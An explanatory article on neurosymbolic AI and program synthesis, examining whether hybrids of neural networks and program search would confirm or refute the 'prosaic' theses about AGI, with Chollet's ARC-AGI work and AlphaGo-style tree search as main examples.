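# Neurosymbolic and program-synthesis AI and the two prosaic theses about AGI

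## The two prosaic theses and how a hybrid can be tested against them

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as computer code, formal logic or a proof checker. Program synthesis, a neighbouring field, constructs programs automatically from examples or a specification. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do or learn roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Some researchers, most prominently François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, hold that AGI will come from joining neural networks to a search over programs. Others expect the methods that AI companies already use to lead to AGI. Their view is called "prosaic", a word that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave this meaning in 2016.

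The two camps sound like opposites, but both could claim to be right if an AGI turned out to be part neural network and part program search. Chollet could point to the search. A defender of the prosaic view could answer that search is among the oldest methods in AI, that the network did all the learning, and that nobody had needed a new idea. Settling the matter requires defining some terms and then stating more exactly what the prosaic side predicted.

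### Neural networks, programs and search

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its parameters, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Engineers give the network examples with known answers instead of writing rules for the task, and training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match those answers. Discover's *An Artificial Neural Network Forms Its Own Memories* explains this process for lay readers.

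Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to reduce its error on the examples, L(θ). The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of the error's slopes, one per parameter, and each training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size. For example, a network with one parameter w might predict y as w times x and train on a single example, x = 2 and y = 6. If w starts at 1, the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16 and its slope is −16. With η = 0.05, the first step raises w to 1.8 and reduces the error to 5.76, and the second raises w to 2.28 and reduces the error to about 2.07. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the error is zero. Deep learning applies this procedure to networks with many layers and, today, often billions of parameters.

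A language model is a neural network trained by gradient descent on a vast body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It produces text by making that prediction repeatedly. Scaling it means giving it more parameters, data and computing power. In reinforcement learning, a network learns from scores instead of known answers. It tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now apply this method to the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. For example, the model works through a mathematics problem in text, an automatic checker marks the final answer, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

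Programs, by contrast, are discrete. A program is an exact list of instructions that a computer carries out step by step, and there is no halfway point between a program that sorts a list and one that reverses it. Changing a single character can stop a program from running. So there is generally no slope to follow, and finding a program means discrete search, which is generating separate candidates and trying them. Moves in a board game and steps in a proof are also discrete.

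Discrete search is difficult because there are so many candidates. In a small language of 20 instructions, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, programs of ten instructions, and each further instruction multiplies the total by 20. Narrowing the choice to three plausible instructions at each position would leave only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 programs. Much of the interest in hybrids, which combine deep learning with discrete search or program synthesis, comes from the hope that a neural network can do this narrowing.

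Programs are attractive because a few examples can be enough to find a correct one, which then works on inputs far outside those examples. Given 2→5, 3→7 and 10→21, a program synthesizer might return "double it and add one", which is as exact for a million as for two. There is little reason to expect a neural network fitted to the same three pairs to be right about a million.

The disagreement is about discrete search, where there is no gradient to follow. Machine learning in general is also a kind of search, as Cold Takes' *Supplement to Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard* explains. An optimization algorithm looks through a space of candidate models for one that does well by some measure on the training data. In deep learning, the candidates are settings of a network's parameters, and the algorithm is gradient descent. All of deep learning could even be described as a search for programs of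 a sort, since a trained network is something that a computer runs, but using the term that broadly would only define the disagreement away.

### What Christiano meant by "prosaic"

Christiano defined prosaic AGI as AGI that involves no "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works. Building it would reveal no "unknown unknowns". Researchers would still have to work out many details, such as which architecture to use, how to keep training stable and which of several approaches works best, but on this view the ideas they need already exist. Christiano's practical test was whether someone could already write down the code and say that it might work, given enough computing power and tuning.

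In 2016 Christiano put the chance of this outcome at more than 10 percent. His reasons were that nobody seemed to have a convincing argument against it, and that over thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of how to think. He also had a practical motive, because if the first AGI might resemble existing systems, work on making it safe could start at once.

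Two years later, in an interview, Christiano spelled out the recipe as defining an objective, defining a very broad class of models, and optimizing over that class. The models could be elaborate, with "attention and internal cognitive workspaces", so the recipe already allowed for networks with added components. The article in Discover describes an early system of that sort, a network that learned from data how to use a computer-like memory. The system learned to answer questions about family trees and the map of the London Underground. A workspace of this kind fits the recipe. Whether a search over programs also fits is a harder question, which the recipe leaves open.

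Christiano counted a wide range of systems as prosaic. For alignment research, Christiano argued, the AI could be treated as a black box that takes inputs, produces outputs, receives scores and improves. It might work in ways that would astonish the machine learning researchers of 2018, and it might not even matter much whether the objective supplied gradients. Read literally, this includes a system that learns by searching over programs, provided that people train it by scoring what it does. Such a broad category suited Christiano's aim of finding safety methods that would work on any system of this general kind. It is much less suitable for a forecast about deep learning, because almost no learning system could then count against the forecast. Christiano also allowed for a future in which gradient descent was only one of several techniques in a powerful AI. That describes a hybrid fairly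 well, but Christiano raised it as a reason why research on prosaic systems would still be useful, not as an example of prosaic AGI.

Whether a method is "enough" for AGI also depends on how much computing power it can use. Christiano thought that existing techniques would produce general intelligence with sufficient computing power, because evolution had produced people by a similarly blunt process of variation and selection. A naive comparison with evolution put the required increase at about 20 orders of magnitude. With that much more computing power, very many methods would be enough. A thesis about AGI therefore has content only if "enough" means enough with computing power that somebody could actually afford. This changes what a hybrid would have to achieve, because program search could be indispensable in practice by making the computation affordable, even if it gave networks no ability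 that they lacked in principle.

Issawiki's *Prosaic AI*, a short set of notes, offers one interpretation of the prosaic hypothesis, that *humans* will make no conceptual breakthrough before AGI. It contrasts this with the stronger claim that there is no breakthrough for anyone to make. The weaker claim allows for an AI to discover the missing idea. For example, a neural model might one day invent a program-search method that outperforms the model itself. If that model were already an AGI, the prosaic prediction would have come true before the discovery. If it were something less, the prediction about humans would survive, but the claim that deep learning was enough would look much weaker.

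### A broad claim and a narrow one

People now use "prosaic" for two claims of quite different strength. The labels "broad" and "narrow" are not standard terms and serve only to distinguish them.

The **broad prosaic thesis** is that deep learning, extended by known kinds of method, is enough to reach AGI. The **narrow prosaic thesis** is that continuing to scale language models, including reinforcement learning on their reasoning, is enough to reach AGI.

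If the narrow thesis is true, so is the broad one, because scaled-up language models are a case of deep learning. The reverse does not hold. If AGI needs a different sort of network, or a network attached to a decades-old search algorithm, the narrow thesis is false but the broad one could still be true. This asymmetry is easy to overlook. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue against the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need" and point to persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning in large models. If they are right on both counts, the narrow thesis is false, but the broad thesis could still be true, because the remedy might be to attach a symbolic reasoner of a familiar kind.

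The blog post *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023) is a good example of the narrow usage. It predicts that near-term AGI will probably be an extremely large deep learning model, trained much as today's language models are and then given "amortized model-free" reinforcement learning on a very wide set of tasks. "Model-free" means that the system learns which actions lead to high reward without using a separate model of its environment to plan. "Amortized" means that the work of finding good actions is done during training, so the network can later produce one directly instead of searching for it. Read literally, this version includes no explicit search over discrete candidates, so a machine that needed such a search to reach AGI would contradict it.

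Most statements of the narrow thesis are less definite, especially about tools. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, and the technology blog Educated Guesswork calls it a "brain in a vat". Developers give it tools so that it can act in the world. Under such statements, it is unclear whether a model with a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, still counts as a language model.

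A language model that uses an interpreter arguably still counts as prosaic AI. TechTalks' *The evolution of LLM tool-use from API calls to agentic applications* (2025) reports that newer models are trained with tool use as a native ability, so they learn to use an interpreter through the same process as their other skills. An interpreter is also general-purpose, designed for no particular task. However, it executes symbols by exact rules, which is what neurosymbolic researchers have said networks need. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist whose classification of neurosymbolic systems is the best known, takes this second side. Kautz's research page at the University of Virginia, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, covers giving large language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools and lists a 2025 article by Kautz called *Tools Are All You Need*.

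So both camps can claim the same machine before anyone has built an AGI. A strict reading of the narrow thesis covers only the network and the text it produces. A loose reading also covers any general-purpose tools the model has learned to use. The loose reading is closer to how companies build and sell these systems, but it is much harder to refute. A model with an interpreter can write and run any search program, so the loose reading, taken to its limit, would let almost every hybrid that contains a language model confirm the narrow thesis.

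### Three tests, and a calculator

Since the labels will not settle the matter, it helps to put the same three questions to every hybrid.

Christiano's wording gives the **ingredient test**, which is whether every component of the system was already a known method at the date chosen for the thesis. If so, the system needed no qualitatively new idea about components, though a new arrangement of them can be an idea in its own right. Christiano's allowance for undiscovered details suggests leniency towards rearrangement, but nobody has specified how much is allowed. The result also depends heavily on the chosen date, since the methods known in 2016 differ greatly from those known now.

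The **learning test** is whether the system still learns by gradient descent in neural networks. It comes from the words "deep learning" in the broad thesis. A symbolic part that never changes, such as the rules of chess or a proof checker, doesn't make the system fail, however important that part is. The system fails if its new knowledge accumulates outside the networks, for instance as program code found by discrete search.

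The **removal test**, which bears mostly on the narrow thesis, measures how much performance a system loses when its symbolic part is taken out. Let W(n) be the score of a network of strength n with the symbolic part and A(n) its score alone. The loss is the gap W(n) − A(n), and its trend as n grows matters more than its size. If the gap heads towards zero, the symbolic part was compensating for a weak network. If it holds steady or widens, the symbolic part contributes something that scaling does not replace.

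Measuring the gap requires two precautions. The tasks have to get harder as the networks get stronger, because on an easy benchmark both scores approach 100 percent, which leaves little room for a gap. Search also takes computing power, so the network on its own should get the same total amount, perhaps by reasoning for longer. Otherwise, the gap could reflect the extra computation used for search.

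A language model that calls a calculator is about the simplest hybrid-like system, yet the tests already give conflicting results for it. When asked for 48,271 × 9,306, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The harness, the software that feeds the model inputs and carries out its actions, detects the request, runs the multiplication and inserts the result, 449,209,926, into the text, and the model continues from there.

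A language model with a calculator passes the ingredient test on any recent date, because calculators are old and language models are a known method. It also passes the learning test, because everything it has learned about when to use the calculator and what to type is in the network's parameters, and the calculator learns nothing. In an invented example of the removal test, taking away the calculator cuts a weak model's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 98 to 5 percent, but a stronger model's only from 99 to 90 percent. Since the stronger model loses only 9 points, compared with the weak model's 93, an advocate of the narrow thesis would call its calculator a convenience. But when the numbers have two hundred digits, the stronger model's accuracy also drops to nearly zero without the calculator. The result of the removal test therefore depends on which tasks one thinks AGI has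 to manage, and people are also bad at multiplying two-hundred-digit numbers.

*AI agents that use tools* (Varoquaux, 2025) gives a real example with the same structure. A conversational AI cannot solve a certain complicated equation alone, because there is no general formula for it, so it needs a tool. This example is compatible with the broad thesis. It is also compatible with the narrow thesis on the loose reading, but it is a problem on the strict one.

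With small changes to the calculator case, the other two tests give different results. Suppose the system meets a new type of puzzle, searches through thousands of short programs until one fits, and saves that program for reuse, while the network's parameters stay the same. Every ingredient is decades old, so the system passes the ingredient test. But what it has learned is now a growing library of code, so it fails the learning test. This combination is the most likely to cause disagreement, because the broad thesis includes both "known kinds of method" and "deep learning is enough", and here they support different verdicts. Since deep learning is central to the thesis, the more natural verdict is that the thesis allows a known method to extend the deep learning but not to replace it.

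A system could also pass the learning test and fail the ingredient test. *Foom & Doom 2* discusses "brain-like AGI", which it describes as a yet-to-be-invented form of reinforcement learning in which the system has a model of its world, one component that acts and another that judges how well things are going. If somebody invented such an algorithm and it trained neural networks by gradient descent, it would have this combination of results. The essay also notes that machine learning is a very big category, and bigger still if it includes algorithms nobody has invented yet. Saying that AGI turned out to be machine learning would therefore be a poor defence of the broad thesis, which concerns methods people already have.

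### Sorting the hybrids

Researchers usually sort neurosymbolic systems into the six types that Kautz presented at the AAAI conference in 2020, ordered from least to most closely integrated. Type 1 is ordinary deep learning whose inputs and outputs happen to be symbols, such as words, though the survey *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) says that "some may argue" that including it "is a stretch". In Type 2 a symbolic problem solver uses a network as a subroutine. The standard example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, a method of exploring possible moves. Type 3 puts a neural and a symbolic component side by side, as in systems that answer questions about pictures. In Type 4 symbolic rules shape the network's training, and in Type 5 they enter the error function itself, as a penalty for outputs that break a rule. Type 6 is true symbolic reasoning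 inside a neural engine, and Kautz knew of no system that had achieved it. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still uses the scheme, but notes that several rival taxonomies have appeared and that none has won general acceptance.

Kautz orders hybrids by how closely their neural and symbolic parts are integrated. For testing the prosaic theses, it is more useful to sort them by where the symbolic part sits and what does the learning, which gives four kinds. Kautz's Type 1 includes every language model, so if it is included, even the most prosaic AGI imaginable would count as a success for neurosymbolic AI. His Types 4 and 5 use symbols to train a network, but gradient descent still does the learning.

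In some hybrids a network guides a symbolic engine. The engine runs the search and enforces the rules, and the network suggests where to look or estimates how promising a position is. AlphaGo is an example, so this kind overlaps with Kautz's Type 2. The learning happens in the network, so the learning test is easy to pass. The engine is separate software that an experimenter can switch off.

In other systems, a language model writes code or a formal proof, a computer runs the code against examples or passes the proof to a proof checker, and the failures go back to the model for another attempt. The symbolic part is reduced to checking the model's output. As with the calculator, the question is whether the symbolic part is a tool the language model uses or a component that works alongside it, but the answer matters much more here.

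A third possibility is that the search takes place inside a language model's own reasoning. After reinforcement learning, a model may write out a candidate solution, test it, find a fault and go back to try another, all in its own text and without an outside engine. Such a model passes the learning test and may be the closest yet to Kautz's Type 6. But it has no separate search component to remove, so the removal test needs a substitute, such as limiting how long the model may reason.

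The last kind is program learning without gradient descent. Discrete search does both the learning and the problem-solving, and the system's knowledge takes the form of programs. A neural network may suggest candidates, but it isn't required. Of the four kinds, only this one could refute the broad thesis using ingredients that were already available.

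## Chollet's case for joining program search to deep learning

Chollet's argument for program search starts from his definition of intelligence, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone does not count as intelligence, because developers can give even a crude system enough built-in knowledge or training data to do very well at a fixed task, and the system can still be helpless when the task changes. In an October 2024 talk with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), Chollet compared skill to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new places as the need arises.

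### The definition and its formula

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

I = average over tasks of [ w × GD / (P + E) ]

Here w reflects how much the task matters and the level of skill reached, GD is generalization difficulty, P is priors and E is experience. The full version also averages over the courses of training a system might receive. GD, P and E are fractions of the information in a task's solution, and Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

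Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution that the shortest program fitting the training examples leaves unexplained. If that program already handles the test cases, GD is zero, and mastering the task earns no credit. If the test cases require very different behaviour, GD is close to one. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained at the start, including anything its designers wrote in. Experience is the share that training supplies. It includes only relevant information that the system lacked, so repeating an example it has already absorbed adds nothing.

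Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5 and a weight of 1, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first system needs 0.15 of experience, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.15) = 2. The second needs 0.4, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and is half as intelligent on this task by this measure.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for arbitrary data. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for designing tests and said explicitly that it was not the one true definition of intelligence. He also rejected the idea of a universal intelligence that works equally well on every problem. People, for example, are good at finding a short route through a set of points but bad at finding the longest one. He therefore uses "general" to mean general across roughly the tasks that people can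 do, which is close to the sense of AGI used here.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. A more important limitation for the dispute over the prosaic theses is that Chollet's definition doesn't favour programs over neural networks. A network that picked up new skills from a handful of examples would score as well as a program synthesizer that did the same. Chollet therefore needs a further argument that networks cannot do this, or cannot do it alone.

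### A puzzle and a program that solves it

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles should help little.

The puzzles assume only what the psychological theory of Core Knowledge regards as innate in humans. This includes the expectation that objects persist and move as wholes, the idea that some things are agents with goals, a sense of small numbers, and basic geometry. The puzzles contain no words or learned symbols, not even arrows. Chollet was trying to keep the formula's priors and experience terms low and equal for everyone, so that the remaining score differences would reflect intelligence.

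A small invented puzzle shows the format. Numbers stand for colours, and 0 is the background.

```
             Input      Output

Example 1    1 0 0      0 0 2
             1 1 0      0 2 2
             0 0 0      0 0 0

Example 2    0 0 0      0 0 0
             1 0 0      0 0 2
             0 1 0      0 2 0

Test         0 1 0        ?
             1 1 0
             1 0 0
```

Example 1 fits at least two rules. Either the grid is mirrored left to right, or the coloured cells slide to the right-hand edge, and in both cases colour 1 turns into colour 2. Example 2 rules out sliding, because the coloured cell in its bottom row stays in the middle. That leaves a program of two steps:

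`recolour(mirror(grid), 1, 2)`

For the test grid, the program returns the rows 0 2 0, 0 2 2 and 0 0 2. A synthesizer with four primitives (mirror, slide, rotate, and recolour 1 as 2) could find this program by brute force. It would test each primitive alone and, since none reproduces both examples, then test the sixteen sequences of two. A set of primitives like this one, built for a particular kind of problem, is called a domain-specific language.

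A search of this type won the first ARC contest, which the competition platform Kaggle hosted in 2020. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the newest version of the benchmark, 913 teams entered. The winner was Johan Sokrates Wind, competing as Icecuber. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) reports that his program solved 20.6 percent of the hidden puzzles using 42 hand-written image functions in 142 variants, applied in sequences of up to four. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) explains that the search applied these functions to pieces of the input grids and built a graph of intermediate results until some path through it produced the training outputs.

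Every function took a single input, which kept the number of combinations manageable. With 142 choices at each step, there are 142⁴, or about 407 million, simple chains of four steps and about 8.2 trillion of six. Functions that combined several grids would have made the total grow even faster.

The result is weaker evidence for Chollet's view than it may seem. The winning program did not learn from one puzzle to the next, and its knowledge of the puzzles came from its author, who chose the 42 functions. In Chollet's formula that knowledge counts as priors, which lower the score. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) quotes Wind as writing, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI". The runner-up used 50 hand-made grid operations and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* doubts that such methods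 would approach human performance even with many more operations.

The contest did establish that short programs are a suitable form for the answers. *Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge* (2024) builds on work by Michael Hodel, who devised a domain-specific language for ARC and wrote solutions to all 400 training puzzles. So programs for those puzzles exist, and the difficulty is finding them automatically. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) draws the lesson from the 2020 solvers that search can make up for weak learned knowledge. It also notes that the designers of the second ARC benchmark removed or reworked puzzles that brute force could solve too easily.

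### Two kinds of abstraction

To explain why neither networks nor search is enough on its own, Chollet distinguishes two ways of comparing things. The fullest account is in a 2025 chapter of Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*.

Value-centric abstraction compares things by how similar they are. Someone who sees many beetles can group them into types and judge a new beetle by the type it most resembles. Similarity is a matter of degree, so this kind of abstraction is continuous. It is fast and approximate, and it needs many examples. Chollet thinks that perception and intuition come from it, and that neural networks are very good at it.

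Program-centric abstraction means finding structure that matches exactly. For example, a software engineer might notice that two functions perform the same steps on different data and replace them with one general function. The functions don't have to look alike, as long as their structure matches. This kind of abstraction is discrete and slow, and two examples can be enough. Chollet attributes reasoning and planning to it.

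Sorting illustrates the weakness Chollet sees in using a neural network alone. A network can learn to sort lists of five numbers, but it needs a great deal of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and must be retrained to sort lists of ten. A sorting program takes a few lines of code and works on lists of any length. Chollet says the network has these limits because it learns to interpolate between training points, so it needs examples close to every case it will be given. In the 2024 talk, Chollet added that language models could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, only when the shift was common online.

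Programs have the opposite weakness. To recognize handwritten digits with hand-written rules, a programmer has to code detectors for features such as closed loops and centres of mass. Chollet guesses that thousands of lines of code might reach 90 percent accuracy. A small neural network does better with far less effort. Even for problems that suit programs, the number of candidate programs soon becomes unmanageable.

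Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same diagnosis in *Context-Free LLM Approximation for Guiding Program Synthesis*. They observe that language models often fail to write fully correct programs in unfamiliar domain-specific languages, while purely symbolic search scales poorly to complex problems. They also propose a hybrid, in which a language model's attempts guide the search.

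### How much a guide saves, and what it costs

Chollet's central proposal is to use a neural network's quick, approximate judgement to narrow the search for programs. Chess players do something similar when they calculate a few promising moves in depth and ignore the rest.

If a puzzle's solution is 6 steps long in a language with 50 primitives, there are 50⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, candidate programs. A computer that tests a million per second would need more than four hours to try them all. If a network ranks the primitives at each step and the search keeps only the best 4, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 candidates, which the same computer can test in about four milliseconds.

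The smaller search can miss the correct program, because it cannot recover a step that the network has discarded. If the network keeps the right option 90 percent of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, the correct program survives all six steps with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. The search is then almost four million times smaller, but it fails on nearly half of the puzzles.

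A looser filter may be the better choice. Keeping 10 options per step leaves a million candidates, which still take only a second to check. If that raises the chance of keeping the right option at each step to 98 percent, the search keeps the answer in about 89 percent of cases. A mediocre guide can therefore be very useful if there is enough computing power for a wider search.

Longer programs are a more serious problem. At 20 steps, 4 options per step leave about 1.1 × 10¹² candidates, which would take nearly two weeks to test. With 90 percent accuracy per step, the correct program would be among them only 12 percent of the time. Guidance reduces the number of options per step but not the number of steps. To shorten programs, Chollet proposes a library in which the system saves sequences of steps that prove useful in several tasks as new primitives. A 20-step program might then become five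 steps of four operations each. The library would have to stay well organized, because each new primitive adds an option at every step.

Chollet holds that networks fail on anything unfamiliar, yet he relies on one to guide the search for programs that solve unfamiliar puzzles. Part of the answer is that the network only has to suggest plausible steps, because testing programs on the examples exposes the wrong ones. The rest depends on what Chollet calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis, that apparently new situations are mostly new combinations of a small number of familiar elements. If so, a network trained on the elements can rank them sensibly even when their combination is new. But the hypothesis, if true, also improves the prospects of a network that combines the elements without a separate search engine.

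### From a blog post to a company

In May 2017, before the ARC benchmark existed, Chollet predicted in the Keras blog post *The future of deep learning* that models would become more like programs, blending geometric modules for intuition with algorithmic modules for reasoning. Because such models would mostly not be differentiable, gradient descent would have no slope to follow, and backpropagation, which calculates those slopes, could not be "the whole story". Chollet named genetic algorithms among the alternatives and suggested that systems would assemble new programs from a shared library of subroutines.

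The 2019 paper sketched a solver for ARC that would generate candidate programs in a domain-specific language, reuse fragments that had worked before, and prefer candidates that were simple or resembled earlier solutions. A year later Chollet spoke on the subject at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Palermo (2021), in *Talk Review*, records the talk's outline, which starts with the limits of deep learning, moves to discrete program search, and ends with "bridging both worlds".

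By October 2024, Chollet was offering the proposal as advice on how to win a prize. He and Knoop had launched ARC Prize, a competition with more than $1 million on offer, and were touring American universities to recruit entrants. Chollet described two ways to use a network on the puzzles. It could learn a map of possible grids, in which a line from the input to the output passes near the intermediate grids and so suggests the steps between them. Or it could learn a map of possible programs and direct the search towards the promising regions. Chollet compared this to using a map of the Paris metro, which lets a traveller guess the right direction without tracing every route.

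Chollet also said in the talk that nobody could reach AGI by scaling the current approach alone and that the field would have to "change direction". He expected the eventual solution to ARC to build directly on program search guided by deep learning, and Knoop expected it to come from an outsider rather than a commercial laboratory training massive models.

In January 2025 the two founded a company, Ndea, to pursue the idea. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its initial focus was "deep learning-guided program synthesis". The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns like humans* quotes Chollet as seeing "a small but real chance" of creating AI that learns at least as efficiently as people. The founders compared the state of program synthesis to that of deep learning in 2012, just before its rapid rise, and regarded the two techniques as equally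 important. They thought most laboratories treated program synthesis as only a small part of the solution. *Ndea*, the company's page on the start-up investor Y Combinator's site, lists a team of 15 and names merging deep learning with program synthesis as its first goal.

### Whether a network can learn the programs itself

Chollet argues against relying on networks alone, citing both theory and a record of failures. The theoretical argument is that a trained network is a fixed chain of smooth transformations, which suits pattern recognition but not step-by-step logic such as carrying digits in addition. In the 2024 talk, Chollet called the inability to adapt to novelty an intrinsic limitation "of all deep learning".

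Chollet has conceded that this is not strictly impossible. *Deep Learning with Python* allows that a network could do some reasoning by embedding discrete programs in a continuous space, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. In the AI Podcast Clips interview *François Chollet*, Chollet went further, saying of problems such as understanding physical scenes that "it's always possible to solve these problems with deep learning", but that doing so is extremely inefficient. The claim is therefore about efficiency, especially in the use of data, and has to be settled by evidence.

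A defender of networks can also reply that a network is a fixed chain only within a single pass. A language model writes one fragment of text, reads it back and continues, so it runs in a loop and can use its own text as working memory. To add 4,357 and 8,936, it could write down one column at a time: 7 + 6 is 13, so write 3 and carry 1; 5 + 3 + 1 is 9; 3 + 9 is 12, so write 2 and carry 1; 4 + 8 + 1 is 13. The answer is 13,293. Each column involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 possible cases, and a network can easily be trained on all of them. Interpolation is enough for the columns, and the loop extends the method to numbers longer than any in the training data.

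So a network can, in effect, learn a program and run it, though not perfectly. If it got each column right 99.9 percent of the time, it would add two 1,000-digit numbers correctly only about 37 percent of the time, whereas conventional code would make no mistakes. The network might learn to check its work, or it might use a calculator, as in the example that introduced the removal test.

The record of failures supports Chollet's view that enlarging models and their training data was not enough. *Deep Learning with Python* reports that from 2019 to 2025 developers scaled up base language models (those without extra reasoning at test time) roughly 50,000-fold, while scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0 to about 10 percent. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest base models still did poorly on that benchmark in March 2026.

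Systems that went beyond this kind of scaling did much better, and some did so without a separate program search. In the 2024 ARC Prize, entrants used test-time training, in which the network keeps adjusting its parameters by gradient descent on the examples in the puzzle it is solving. This method reached 53.5 percent on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Networks trained to reason in text scored higher still, and *PotARCin* (2026) describes the benchmark as nearly saturated. The models of 2019 to 2024 that Chollet criticized did lack something, but gradient descent could supply much of it.

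Chollet has responded by grouping these methods together as "test-time adaptation", which covers training on the puzzle's examples and searching through either reasoning steps in text or symbolic programs. On this account, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is a success for adaptation and not for scale. This is a fair reading of what base models lacked, but it supports a weaker claim than the original one, because a system can adapt at test time without searching through discrete programs.

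There are reasons to read the ARC-AGI-1 scores with some caution. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that, by accident or design, recent models have trained on so many ARC-like puzzles that they have less need to adapt. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used ARC's standard numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt did not mention it. *PotARCin* asks whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that defining AGI so tightly around one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. This last objection would also weaken the conclusions Chollet drew when the scores were low.

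The success of hybrids shows that their design works, but not that other designs must fail. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, nevertheless concludes from their results that compositional representations and learning how to learn are necessary for high performance. The survey also finds that systems of similar accuracy differ in cost by a factor of more than a thousand, and takes this as support for Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. Cost matters a great deal in practice, but Chollet's 2019 formula measures priors and experience and has no term for computing power, so an expensive search that learns from three examples could still score well.

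### Where the proposal stands on the two theses

Chollet rejects the narrow prosaic thesis, that scaling language models is enough for AGI. The statement that the field must change direction was aimed at this view, and a company founded on program synthesis would have little purpose if the thesis were true.

The position on the broad thesis is less clear. Knoop said in the 2024 talk that the missing ingredient might be "as fundamental as deep learning itself", which seems to deny that known methods are enough. But the basic method the talk recommended was not new. Chollet's 2017 post already cited AlphaGo as an early example of the blend, and genetic search over programs is older still. If guided search counts as a known method, a system that reached AGI by using a network to guide program search would pass the ingredient test.

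Extending AlphaGo's method from moves to programs might be difficult. Go has fixed rules and a limited set of legal moves, whereas a program synthesizer for the world at large would need primitives that nobody has written yet. Chollet said in the podcast interview that rule-based models could certainly be learned but that "we just don't really know how to do it". If learning them required a new principle for inventing primitives, that would count strongly against the broad thesis, even though search and neural networks are both old.

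Chollet's plan passes the learning test if the system discards each program once it has solved its puzzle, because then only the network retains anything. It fails if the system saves its programs in a growing library, as Chollet has proposed since 2017. The library is also supposed to make long programs practical to find, so the more ambitious version of the plan is the one that conflicts with the broad thesis.

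If, as Chollet argues, networks lack half of what intelligence requires, then taking away the program search in the removal test should lower a strong network's performance about as much as a weak one's, provided that the puzzles are new to both.

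## Neural networks that guide a symbolic engine

AlphaGo, Chollet's 2017 example of such a blend, and the systems modelled on it run much the same loop. A neural network takes the current state of a problem and suggests a few next steps, or estimates how promising the state is. A hand-written symbolic engine carries out the suggested steps by exact rules, rejects any that break those rules, and records the results. The loop repeats until the engine reaches a win, a proof or a program that fits the task.

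### Tree search in AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, and a typical position offers a couple of hundred legal moves. Chess programs had long scored positions with hand-written rules, but according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found rules that worked for Go. AlphaGo therefore learned from databases of games. Its policy network gave each legal move a probability, and its value network estimated who would win from a position.

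AlphaGo used both networks in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time:

1. From the current position, the program follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
2. The rules of Go determine the legal moves there, and the policy network gives each one a probability.
3. The value network estimates the chance of winning. AlphaGo also played a quick game to the end from that position and averaged the two results.
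4. The program updates the average value of every move on the path to that position.

After thousands of rounds, it plays the move that it has tried most often.

In AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, the most promising move is the one with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 16 tries. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 12 tries and an average value of 0.50, so it scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 4/13, or about 0.68. Move B has a probability of 0.3, 3 tries and an average value of 0.55, so it scores 0.55 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.85. The search tries B next, although the network gave A a higher probability. If the network underrates a good move, the search reaches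 it later but does not exclude it, whereas a filter that keeps only the best few options can discard the answer permanently.

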